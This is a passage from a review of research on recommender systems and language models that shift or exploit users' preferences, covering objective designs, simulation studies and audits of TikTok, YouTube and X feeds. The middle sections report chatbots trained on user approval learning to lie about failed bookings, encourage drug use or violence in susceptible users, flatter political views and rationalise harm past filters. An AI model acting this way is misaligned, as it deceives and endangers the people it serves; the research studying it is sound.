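| Privileged reward | Ratings by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | A policy that no possible version of the person rates below inaction | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Recommenders trained to maximise long-run clicks are closest to real-time reward, while language models trained on people's approval of finished answers are closer to final reward.

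Under initial reward, a system is judged by the user's original preferences and can still end up changing them, although it seems to have no reason to. In an example the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that maximises his original ratings pushes him into poetry, which changes his preferences. It then keeps him there because this fulfils his original ambition, even though he is now miserable and rates every day at −10.

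These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often. A designer might reasonably accept an objective that fails for Derek if few users resemble him. Carroll and colleagues similarly observe that people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve. Their result is a stronger objection to the claim that a feed serves "what users want" when the claim doesn't specify when they want it.

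### Safe shifts, causal paths and consent

Designers can list some preference changes they trust and penalise departures from them, without having to define the right preferences. Carroll and colleagues call the trusted changes "safe shifts". Their 2022 paper treats both sets of comparison preferences as safe and calls those from a random feed "natural". The reasoning is that a system that stays close to trusted changes is unlikely to do much harm, even if nobody can say which changes are best.

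No list of safe changes is complete, so the penalty will also apply to some welcome changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related problem with scoring recommendations by a model of the user's earlier preferences. If someone becomes interested in politics for reasons of their own, such a system will keep showing them little political content.

A random feed is also a doubtful baseline for "natural" preferences. If one party publishes three-quarters of the political posts, about three-quarters of the political posts in a random feed will come from that party. The "natural" preferences would then partly reflect that party's output, and a penalty for departing from them would protect its advantage.

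Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive to manipulate. They use the term "delicate state" for a part of the world that is easy to harm deliberately and for which it is hard to specify a good reward. Political beliefs are one of their examples, because it may be unethical to rank them. Under their method, the system can still affect users' beliefs, but the reward calculation ignores that effect. The designers choose a default action and estimate what the user's beliefs would have been under it. They then calculate the reward for every other action as if the user held those beliefs.

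If the default in the three-step example is a moderate item, the calculation treats the user's taste as unshifted, and each partisan item earns 0.4. The partisan path then totals 1.2 and the moderate path 1.5, so the system chooses moderate items. This method avoids having to guess the size of a penalty.

The weakness appears if a partisan item earns 0.6 at first. The path-specific calculation then gives it 1.8 over three steps, against 1.5 for moderate items, so the system shows it for its immediate clicks and the user's views shift anyway. The calculation removes the incentive to change people, but it doesn't penalise changing them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also assume what they call stability, meaning that side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and are influenced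 from many directions. That is a reasonable guess about someone who reads two newspapers and argues with colleagues, but a weaker one about someone who gets most of their news from a single feed.

Experiments alone cannot identify these path-specific effects beyond one step, because the calculation combines the consequences of one action with the beliefs that would have followed a different action. Designers therefore have to rely on a causal model of their users, and errors in the model carry over into the objective.

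*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that causal analysis overlooks the central issue, because some people want their tastes to change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as enjoying celebrity gossip but wishing one didn't. People also care how their preferences change, and may welcome a change that comes from study but object to the same change if a feed causes it. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change the user and ask permission before showing it, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers about content. The recommender could also show people what it has inferred about them and let them correct it.

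Of these proposals, this one addresses manipulation most directly, because it is based on what people would object to. But it is an untested sketch. Asking users before every post would be intolerable, and asking a useful question requires predicting long-term effects, which no platform has shown it can do. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender might change the user's meta-preferences and then obtain consent. They think this would be harder than changing ordinary preferences, since meta-preferences are more stable, but they don't say how much harder.

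### Short horizons and repeated retraining

A simpler safeguard is to keep the planning horizon short. Some critics of the formal models think deployed recommenders already don't plan far enough ahead to manipulate anyone. X's published formula gives this objection some support, since it scores a post by adding up the predicted responses to that post. But not all recommenders have short horizons. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues described optimisation for long-term engagement as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

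Platforms can have legitimate reasons for optimising over longer horizons. Suppose a misleading headline gets 0.6 clicks now but reduces trust in the feed, so that each later item gets 0.3, while honest headlines get 0.5 each throughout. The misleading headline does better over one step, but over three steps it leads to a total of 1.2 clicks, compared with 1.5 for honest headlines. According to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon gives a system time for slower kinds of influence and makes delayed gains worth pursuing, but it also makes delayed losses count, so no single length is safe in every case.

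Building a myopic system is also harder than it sounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that change the data they will later receive, for example by changing their users' interests or driving some users away. They call an incentive hidden if the learning method does not respond to it, even though acting on it would improve performance. They are concerned that an apparently harmless change to the training method can cause it to start responding to a hidden incentive.

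One of their tests has the same structure as the three-step example. In each round a learner can "cooperate", which lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to count only the current round, so it should never cooperate. Ordinary learners behaved as expected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations the learners often came to cooperate, although each was still set to maximise only its current reward. One likely reason is that selection favoured learners that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

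Krueger and colleagues also found this behaviour without selection. They tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with a horizon of one step and no population. In three of five runs, it settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so cooperation tended to coincide with the bonus for having just cooperated, and the method credited that bonus to the current action instead of the previous one.

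The researchers then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users visited more often if the top article matched their interests. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, but users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically narrowed to a single type after a few hundred steps. The researchers had built some change into the simulation, so the finding is the extra change that selection produced, which appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

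Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. It greatly reduced cooperation in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

Product development can resemble this kind of selection. Suppose a team gives one group of users a version that shows moderate items and another group a version that shows partisan ones, then releases whichever gets more clicks over three steps. The partisan version wins by 2.0 to 1.5 even if neither version can plan, because the team introduced the long horizon by counting clicks over all three steps.

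Krueger and colleagues did not test ordinary retraining, which is a different case. A myopic model retrained every night on the latest clicks still does worse by showing an unshifted user the partisan item, which gets 0.4 clicks rather than 0.5. But recommenders often show a few random items to gather data. If one item in twenty is a partisan item shown for this purpose, and one exposure permanently shifts a user, the chance of a shift within 50 items is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. After the shift, the retrained model correctly predicts 0.8 clicks for partisan items and shows nothing else. Asking users for their preferences again doesn't help, because shifted users prefer what the feed shows.

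Real people surely change more slowly than this and sometimes change back, and audits would have to establish whether such loops occur on X. Still, the calculation shows that the objection covers only part of the problem. A myopic model has no incentive to use eight recommendations to provoke someone, as the system in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation did. That strategy requires either planning or selection on later results, whereas gradual drift can happen without them. A path-specific objective inside the model would not stop the drift, or stop a team from releasing whichever version had collected more clicks. To detect either problem, a company would have to measure how its test users' preferences changed and consider the results when deciding what to release.

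## Simulated platforms and training experiments with language models

A recommender can only choose among items that other people have written, whereas a language model can write whatever earns it a high reward. Researchers have tested the effects of this by training chatbots to please users simulated by other language models. Simulating users gives researchers full control over the feedback and puts no real user at risk, but the results depend on how the simulated users behave.

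### Training a chatbot on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to write more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, repeating this until ratings stopped rising.

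Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking but could not see that the booking tool had failed. They rated the chatbot lower when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that it had booked the ticket, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. Users tempted by drugs, theft or violence approved of encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. When users were unsure about a harmful step such as trying cigarettes, it learned to leave out the risks. On political topics, it inferred each user's opinion from the question and learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

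The chatbot agreed with each user, whatever their politics, so the political result is not partisan capture. A researcher who sent it matching requests from left and right might find no skew and miss this behaviour.

Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the chatbot did not need the long horizon on which many formal models of manipulation depend. It could exploit weaknesses users already had, without first changing the users. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not rise much further.

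At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. That is unrealistic for people seeking help with an addiction, many of whom would value a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users in this setting reward sound advice and a minority reward encouragement of their harmful behaviour. The users' background descriptions included clues about which kind they were, such as signs that someone depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sound advice.

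This happens because the chatbot earns the most reward by treating the two groups differently. Sound advice for everyone pleases 98% of users and harmful advice for everyone pleases 2%, but a chatbot that can tell the groups apart can please them all. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so other cues were enough. A commercial chatbot that remembers earlier conversations would have many cues to learn from.

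### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harm in the setting about drugs, theft and violence, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

The tests for flattery and toxicity were poor at detecting the behaviour. Training on approval often left scores unchanged, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

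The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. In the political setting, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

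The chatbot's written reasoning was not a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues asked it to reason before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Filtering still seems worth doing, since it removed some harm. But a developer would also have to read conversations from training, particularly highly rated ones, because the targeted behaviour appears there.

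### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write messages that an audience would prefer to a rival's. The models wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people with short biographies chose between the messages in each pair, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. In a version called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm.

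The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% against the untrained model would mean no gain.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
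| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Most of these harms increased even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The large exception was Llama's posts, which won more often while containing less disinformation. Competition for attention therefore does not always reward falsehood, even in this simulation.

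The figures in El and Zou's abstract look more alarming, partly because they are relative increases. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, or about 31 more false posts in every 1,000. The abstract also pairs some results from different training runs. For example, it sets a 4.9-point gain in vote share, which came from Llama, beside a 22.3% increase in disinformation, which came from a Qwen model that gained 2.4 points.

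El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by details such as age, education and income. Populism rose again, by 19% on average, but the average change in election disinformation was zero. The populism result is therefore more robust, and it is also more relevant to hostility between parties. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained model wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution. El and Zou count such language as a harm, though they accept that populism can express genuine public feeling. A real candidate might have used the same words, but the model produced them because its training rewarded language that won over the audience.

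The harm checks matched human annotators on 88 of 100 sampled messages. That level of agreement is reasonable for detecting a large change, but it is weak evidence for a shift as small as Llama's in sales, which was a third of a percentage point.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) made fabrication easier to detect by using historical London trials, each with a fixed list of evidence. Their models played the prosecutors and were rewarded for raising a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. When the juror's belief began at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller of the two main models. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the models were rewarded equally for persuading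 with either. One weakness is that the same model played the juror and judged the prosecutor's tactics, so its quirks could affect both.

A list of forbidden tactics in the instructions helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Teaching the model to recognise fabrications made it almost perfectly accurate at that task but barely changed its behaviour. A direct penalty worked better, cutting the number of improper tactics by more than half, but it made the model clearly less persuasive. Wei and colleagues got their best results by combining the penalty with instructions and examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model. A company would have to accept some loss of persuasiveness, which would be difficult if it were losing customers to a less careful rival.

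Training on outcomes does not always have a visible effect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), fifty steps of training with the same basic method as Wei and colleagues changed the rate of deception by only 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Wei and colleagues trained for at least a hundred steps, which may explain the different results, but the tasks also differed.

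When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on their election data, OpenAI's training service rejected it, although they found no comparable block for sales or social media. A campaign could avoid this restriction by using an open model, as El and Zou did in their main experiment.

### Division without engagement ranking

A platform could become divided without anyone training a model to persuade. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a network of 500 simulated users, mostly played by GPT-4o-mini. Each user had the age, income, party loyalty and interests of a respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, users wrote posts about news headlines, reposted other users' posts and decided whom to follow.

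The users sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index:

E–I index = (follows between groups − follows within groups) / all follows

The average was −0.84, so about 8% of follows crossed group lines. Attention was also very unequal, with the top 10% of users holding 75–80% of all followers. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11), so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

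Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems arose without a recommendation algorithm. Their basic feed does not quite support this, since half of its ten posts came from strangers and the system favoured posts with many reposts. Their "chronological" version is a better test because it replaced the popular posts from strangers with recent ones. Users still followed their own side, so engagement ranking was not necessary for partisan sorting in this simulation. The ranking did contribute to inequality in follower counts, since the most-followed user had an average of 203 followers in the basic version and 56 in the chronological one.

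The researchers tested six changes in all.

| Change | Following across groups | Concentration of attention | Link between partisanship and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order for strangers' posts | No improvement | Much lower | Stronger |
| Favour posts with few reposts | No measurable change | Lower | No measurable change |
| Favour posts from the other side | Little change | Little change | Little change |
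| Favour empathetic and reasoned posts | Up from about 8% to 13% | Slightly higher | Much weaker |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide user biographies | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg call the fourth change a bridging algorithm, but it scores a post's wording. Bridging-based ranking usually means scoring posts by approval from people who normally disagree, so the result provides little evidence about that approach.

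They also call their results upper bounds, because they made each change stronger than a real company would. The results are upper bounds only if real users respond no more strongly than simulated ones. The study also did not measure dislike of the other party. People can follow only their own side without disliking the other, and a feed could reduce hostility without changing whom people follow.

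### Do simulated people respond as real ones do?

These experiments can show that training a chatbot on approval is enough, under the conditions tested, to make it target susceptible users without anyone asking for it. They don't show how often this happens in deployed services. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% share of users who reward harmful advice in their experiment, and did not estimate it from real people. Estimating how often targeting happens in deployed services would require the real share, how often such people rate answers, and how much a company relies on their ratings.

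Simulated voters may be easier to fool than real ones because, as El and Zou point out, real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. However, many real voters never check a claim. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) found measurable differences between human posts and those simulated by language models. The differences were smaller when the models had been trained on human posts than when they had only received instructions.

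A further worry is that a language model's training data includes descriptions of the behaviour it is supposed to simulate. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that a model may recognise the social theory behind an experiment and produce the behaviour that theory predicts. If a simulated Republican follows only Republicans, this might reflect how people behave, or only how the training data describes Republicans.

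Small choices in a simulation's set-up can also change its results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents in a cooperation game the same personality, written either as prose or as a bulleted list. The format changed the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 but by about one point with DeepSeek-V3.2. In their simulated social network, lengthening the feed from five posts to ten made users interact slightly more with their own side, but changing how much users remembered made no significant difference.

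Ye and colleagues did not re-run Larooij and Törnberg's simulation. Larooij and Törnberg had repeated their basic version with two other models and found the same broad patterns. This answers part of the criticism, but they did not test the six changes with those models. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) re-ran a different echo-chamber study and reproduced its main result, but the result weakened when simpler agents replaced the original ones.

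Testing real people is the best answer to these doubts. El and Zou did this for sales, and Llama's trained pitches won 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated 55.9%. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people. It does not show that real buyers reward deception, and El and Zou did not repeat the test for votes or social media.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulation of X with an earlier experiment on people. Adding news to a feed increased attention to news in both, but the human study measured watching and the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows, so the results agree mostly in direction. Moving two news posts to the top of a 40-post feed had the largest effect in the simulation, raising news from 7.6% to 40.8% of all actions.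 Li and colleagues had no human result to compare with that figure. Each simulated user also read all 40 posts at once, whereas a person scrolls and stops, so position may affect the two differently.

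## Audits of what deployed feeds show

Simulations cannot establish what a real platform shows its users, so researchers also audit deployed feeds. Some run test accounts, and others ask real users to share what appears in their feeds. Test accounts allow cleaner comparisons because researchers control everything each account watches. Feeds from real users show what people receive in practice, but they are harder to compare because no two people behave alike.

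### How researchers build and train a test account

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues used test accounts to study TikTok's "For You" feed during the presidential campaign. TikTok suits this method because its feed plays one recommended video after another, so users have little say in what comes next. A longer preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the procedure.

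Each week from 30 April to 4 November 2024, the team created 21 accounts and gave each its own phone. The accounts had common American names and ages from 22 to 24. The team chose New York as a likely Democratic state, Texas as a likely Republican state and Georgia as a swing state, and used false GPS positions and private servers to make the accounts appear to be in those states. In each state, it trained three accounts on Democratic content and three on Republican content. It left three more Georgia accounts untrained as a control group. At the end of each week, the team wiped the phones.

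The researchers trained each account by having it watch up to 50 recent videos, for a minute each, from each of eight channels that supported its assigned party. They had matched the two parties' channels by followers and likes so that neither side trained on much more popular material. After a day's pause, the account moved to the For You feed, where it watched ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each. It treated every video alike, so a Democratic account could not lead the feed to show it more attacks on Democrats by watching them for longer, as an angry person might.

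Many runs failed because TikTok suspended the account or the phone lost its connection. The researchers therefore paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and counted only as many recommendations as the less active account in each pair had watched. They dropped pairs in which either account had watched fewer than 150. Of 567 runs, 323 remained.

Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, looked at what TikTok recommended to each of their 25 trained accounts to confirm that it had picked up the intended political leaning. They retrained accounts that failed this check and excluded those that failed again. This produces clearly distinct groups, but it could hide a real asymmetry if one party's accounts were harder to train. They found that accounts saw largely the same top comments under a video, whatever their politics,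 but under some videos the order of the comments differed more between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts than among accounts with the same leaning.

### What TikTok recommended in 2024

Ibrahim and colleagues analysed more than 280,000 recommendations and found that Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more co-partisan content than Democratic-trained ones, while Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more cross-partisan content. These figures appear to be percentage points, since they add up to 19 and the preprint reports an overall skew of about 0.2. If so, a Republican-trained account saw 11 or 12 more videos from its own side per 100 political videos than a Democratic-trained account saw from its own. Only about a fifth of the distinct videos the team classified were political, so the difference is roughly two or three per 100 videos of all kinds.

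Three language models read each video's transcript and voted on whether the video was political and whether it supported or attacked a party. On a sample of 500, their majority verdict on stance matched that of three political science students 95.7% of the time. But only 40,264 of the 176,252 distinct videos had an English transcript. The researchers checked a large sample of the rest and found no significant difference in its partisan mix, but transcripts miss any message conveyed only in pictures or tone of voice.

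Attacks on the other party account for most of the imbalance. Both groups of accounts saw more attacks than praise. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that Democratic-trained accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican-trained accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time. The skew was much smaller among videos that praised a party. A Democrat with a feed like this would see little Republican campaigning but would often see attacks on Democrats.

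The imbalance also varied by subject. More than half of the partisan videos that Democratic-trained accounts saw about foreign policy and the war in Gaza came from the Republican side. For Republican-trained accounts, the share from the Democratic side was highest on abortion, at only 25%.

It is less clear which channels were responsible. Among the trained accounts, 27% of TikTok's recommendations of videos from Donald Trump's channel went to Democratic-trained accounts, while 15% of those from Kamala Harris's channel went to Republican-trained accounts. The published abstract accordingly describes the asymmetries as concentrated among Republican channels with a large reach. But in a preprint regression that adjusts for several other factors, the most-followed channels were less likely than smaller ones to reach the opposing side's accounts, so a few famous politicians probably do not explain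 the whole pattern.

### Whether engagement explains the skew

TikTok might have recommended more Republican videos because more of them existed or because users liked them more. The preprint compares the 50 most-followed channels on each side.

| Top 50 channels | Democratic-aligned | Republican-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Followers, total | 66.8 million | 87.3 million |
| Likes, total | 2.6 billion | 1.78 billion |
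| Videos published | 83,703 | 48,642 |
| Likes per video, calculated from the totals | about 31,000 | about 37,000 |

Republican channels had more followers and more likes per video, while Democratic channels had more videos and more likes in total. The researchers identified these channels from videos that TikTok had shown their accounts, so the table is not an independent count of what was available on the platform.

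Ibrahim and colleagues tested the role of engagement by calculating what the accounts would have seen if popularity alone had determined the recommendations. They drew random samples in which each video's chance of selection was proportional to, for example, its number of likes, and measured the partisan skew of each sample.

In a hypothetical case, a pool has 60 Republican videos with 1,000 likes each and 40 Democratic videos with 2,000 likes each. The Republican videos have 60,000 likes in total and the Democratic videos have 80,000, so a sample weighted by likes would be about 43% Republican. If test accounts instead received 60% Republican videos, likes could not explain the higher Republican share.

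The researchers repeated this with 16 measures of engagement, including comments, shares, followers and combined scores. They ran each measure in three versions, two of which favoured newer videos, for 48 models in all. The observed Republican skew was well above what any model predicted, and most predicted a Democratic skew.

This is good evidence that TikTok was not only passing on what was popular, but weaker evidence against engagement ranking as platforms practise it. X's formula, for example, uses each viewer's predicted response, which a video's total likes may predict poorly. A video with 10,000 likes from Republicans could still hold the attention of young Democrats who watch to the end in disbelief, and only TikTok can measure that attention.

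The researchers used comments to test whether Democrats engaged more with Republican videos than Republicans did with Democratic ones. Comments that favoured the opposing party made up 10.3% of the total on Republican videos and 13.4% on Democratic ones, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjusting for such comments and for other engagement measures, Democratic-trained accounts were still 2.8 times as likely to receive a cross-partisan video. However, comments may miss some engagement, because people who watch a video in disbelief do not necessarily comment on it.

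The team also estimated how large a lead Republican videos would need on a hidden measure of engagement to explain the whole skew. Republican videos led on four public measures, but the best combination of these explained only 5.7% of the skew. Their lead on the hidden measure would have to be about nine times as large as their lead on that combination, or 98 times as large as their lead in likes. The researchers consider this unlikely. But the lead in likes may be small, in which case a lead 98 times as large could be plausible. If Democrats and Republicans react differently to attacks on their own side, the difference might barely show in public totals.

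Engagement may still explain why both groups saw so many attacks. In *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025) analysed 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently drew more engagement. That finding does not explain why anti-Democratic videos reached Democratic-trained accounts more often than anti-Republican videos reached Republican-trained ones.

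### Uneven training and TikTok's objection

Republican accounts watched fewer training videos on average (about 310 to 320) than Democratic accounts (about 340 to 380) because Republican channels had fewer videos available, particularly in the first months. The researchers adjusted for this in their analysis. The difference is also unlikely to have caused the result, since less training should make a feed less partisan, and the Republican feeds were more partisan.

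A more serious problem, which the researchers acknowledge in their own account of the work, is that the Republican training channels were more often independent creators, while the Democratic ones were more often officeholders. One pair, for example, matched the Democratic congressman Jeff Jackson with the commentator Ben Shapiro. TikTok's system might treat someone who watches members of Congress as interested in politics generally, and someone who watches commentators as interested in one side. That would give Democratic-trained accounts a more mixed feed even if the system treated the two parties alike. Researchers could test this by training both sets of accounts only on officeholders, then both only on commentators.

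TikTok objected more broadly that an experiment with fake accounts "does not reflect how people actually use TikTok", in a statement quoted in Truthout's *TikTok Algorithm Favored Conservative Content in 2024 POTUS Race, Study Suggests*. The company added that people can shape their feeds with more than a dozen tools.

TikTok is right that few people watch every video for up to ten seconds and never like, share or skip one. Someone who skipped every attack on their own party would probably see fewer of them, so the audit is a poor guide to the exact size of the skew for real users. But both sets of accounts behaved in the same artificial way, and TikTok does not explain in its statement why the results differed between the two parties. Nor does it give figures for how many people use its controls, which matter less if few do.

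The researchers also surveyed about 1,000 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they had seen an increase in content aligned with their own party. This supports the audit only weakly, because the survey recorded impressions. When the researchers asked an open question about changes to the feed as a whole, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned a shift towards either party.

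### YouTube's left lean and accounts that copy real users

Several of the same researchers had already found the opposite lean on YouTube. Their study, *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), used test accounts with six political profiles, from far left to far right. YouTube's recommendations drew accounts away from both extremes, but more strongly from the far right. The recommendations also leaned left for accounts that had not watched anything.

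Much the same group of researchers found opposite leans on TikTok and YouTube, which makes it harder to dismiss the TikTok result as a product of their politics. The contrast is also evidence against the general claim that engagement ranking favours the right. The direction seems to depend on the platform and the period, although the two studies also differed in design. Whether the YouTube lean was unfair again depends on the baseline. For example, it might be fair if the baseline accounts for accuracy and far-right channels made more false claims.

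Both audits used invented viewing histories, so neither could separate a recommender's influence from a real user's choices. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They had pairs of automated accounts replay the first part of a real user's viewing history, so that YouTube had the same information about both. One account then continued watching what the user had watched, while the other picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule.

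Suppose 40 of the next 100 videos a man watches are highly partisan. An account that copies his choices also watches 40 partisan videos, while an account that follows YouTube's recommendations watches 25. He would have seen 15 fewer partisan videos by following the recommendations, so the recommender cannot be pushing him beyond his own choices.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content, on average, than the real users they were compared with. The difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of such content. The researchers also switched accounts with partisan histories to moderate videos. The recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting the old preference after about 30 videos, whatever the earlier history, while those on the homepage changed more slowly.

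These results are strong evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommender drives most users towards partisan extremes, at least after the company changed its system in 2019. They are compatible with the left lean, because a recommender can be more moderate than its users and still treat the two sides differently. But the platform can also influence what users choose. If years of recommendations had given the man his taste for partisan videos, this method would count that taste as his own.

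The same approach would answer TikTok's objection better than adding more passive accounts. Researchers could replay the histories of consenting Democratic and Republican users, including what they skipped and liked, and compare the resulting recommendations. This would be harder than on YouTube because TikTok users choose mainly by staying on a video or swiping away, and researchers would need precise viewing times to reproduce those choices.

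### Twitter's control group and readers' own ratings

Huszár and colleagues compared the feeds of real Twitter users, using a random 1% of users assigned to a chronological feed as the control group. This avoided both problems with test accounts, because the users were real and had not chosen their feed. The data came from 2020, before Elon Musk bought the company, so the result describes the platform before it became X.

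"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" shows what a skew can look like. In Canada, the algorithm increased the reach of tweets from Liberal politicians by 43% and from Conservatives by 167%, compared with the chronological feed. Because both parties gained, a Liberal politician who looked only at her own audience would have had no reason to complain. Outsiders could not have detected the difference without the control group of users who were kept on the chronological feed, and they cannot repeat the study on X unless the company runs such a group and shares the data. Several of the researchers worked at Twitter.

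Milli and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) audited Twitter's algorithmic and chronological feeds without the company's cooperation by collecting both from volunteers. Readers gave lower ratings to the political tweets that the algorithm selected than to those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's selections also contained more anger and more hostility to the other party, and readers said these tweets made them feel worse about that party. The audit does not identify which kind of engagement is responsible for these differences.

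### Replies and values on X

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 Americans who used X in September and October 2024. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the researchers used quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and participants installed a browser extension that collected their For You and Following feeds.

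Participants also completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The researchers scored posts for the same values so they could check whether, for example, a person who cared about tolerance saw posts that expressed it. They call a post "misaligned" if its values clash with the user's.

Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that posts from accounts people followed reflected their values, but the For You feed was more likely to show posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. Unlike the tweet ratings that Milli and colleagues collected, this measure uses values that people reported separately, so a momentary reaction to a post could not affect it.

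Comparing the two feeds is not enough to show that X favours misaligned posts, because the For You feed also includes posts from strangers. Suppose one user cares a lot about tolerance, and 40% of the posts from accounts she follows express it. Another user cares little about it, and only 10% of the posts from accounts he follows do. If half of each For You feed came from random strangers, 20% of whose posts expressed tolerance, the share would fall to 30% in her feed and rise to 15% in his. The feed would seem to work against both users' values, even though the ranking had not responded to those values.

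The evidence on replies suggests a mechanism that the presence of strangers would not create. People sometimes reply to a post because they object to it, and Epstein told 404 Media that the clash between people's values and the posts they engaged with showed up in replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the researchers argue that X's system learns most strongly from them. When a user replies to object to a post, the system predicts more replies to similar posts and shows the user more of them.

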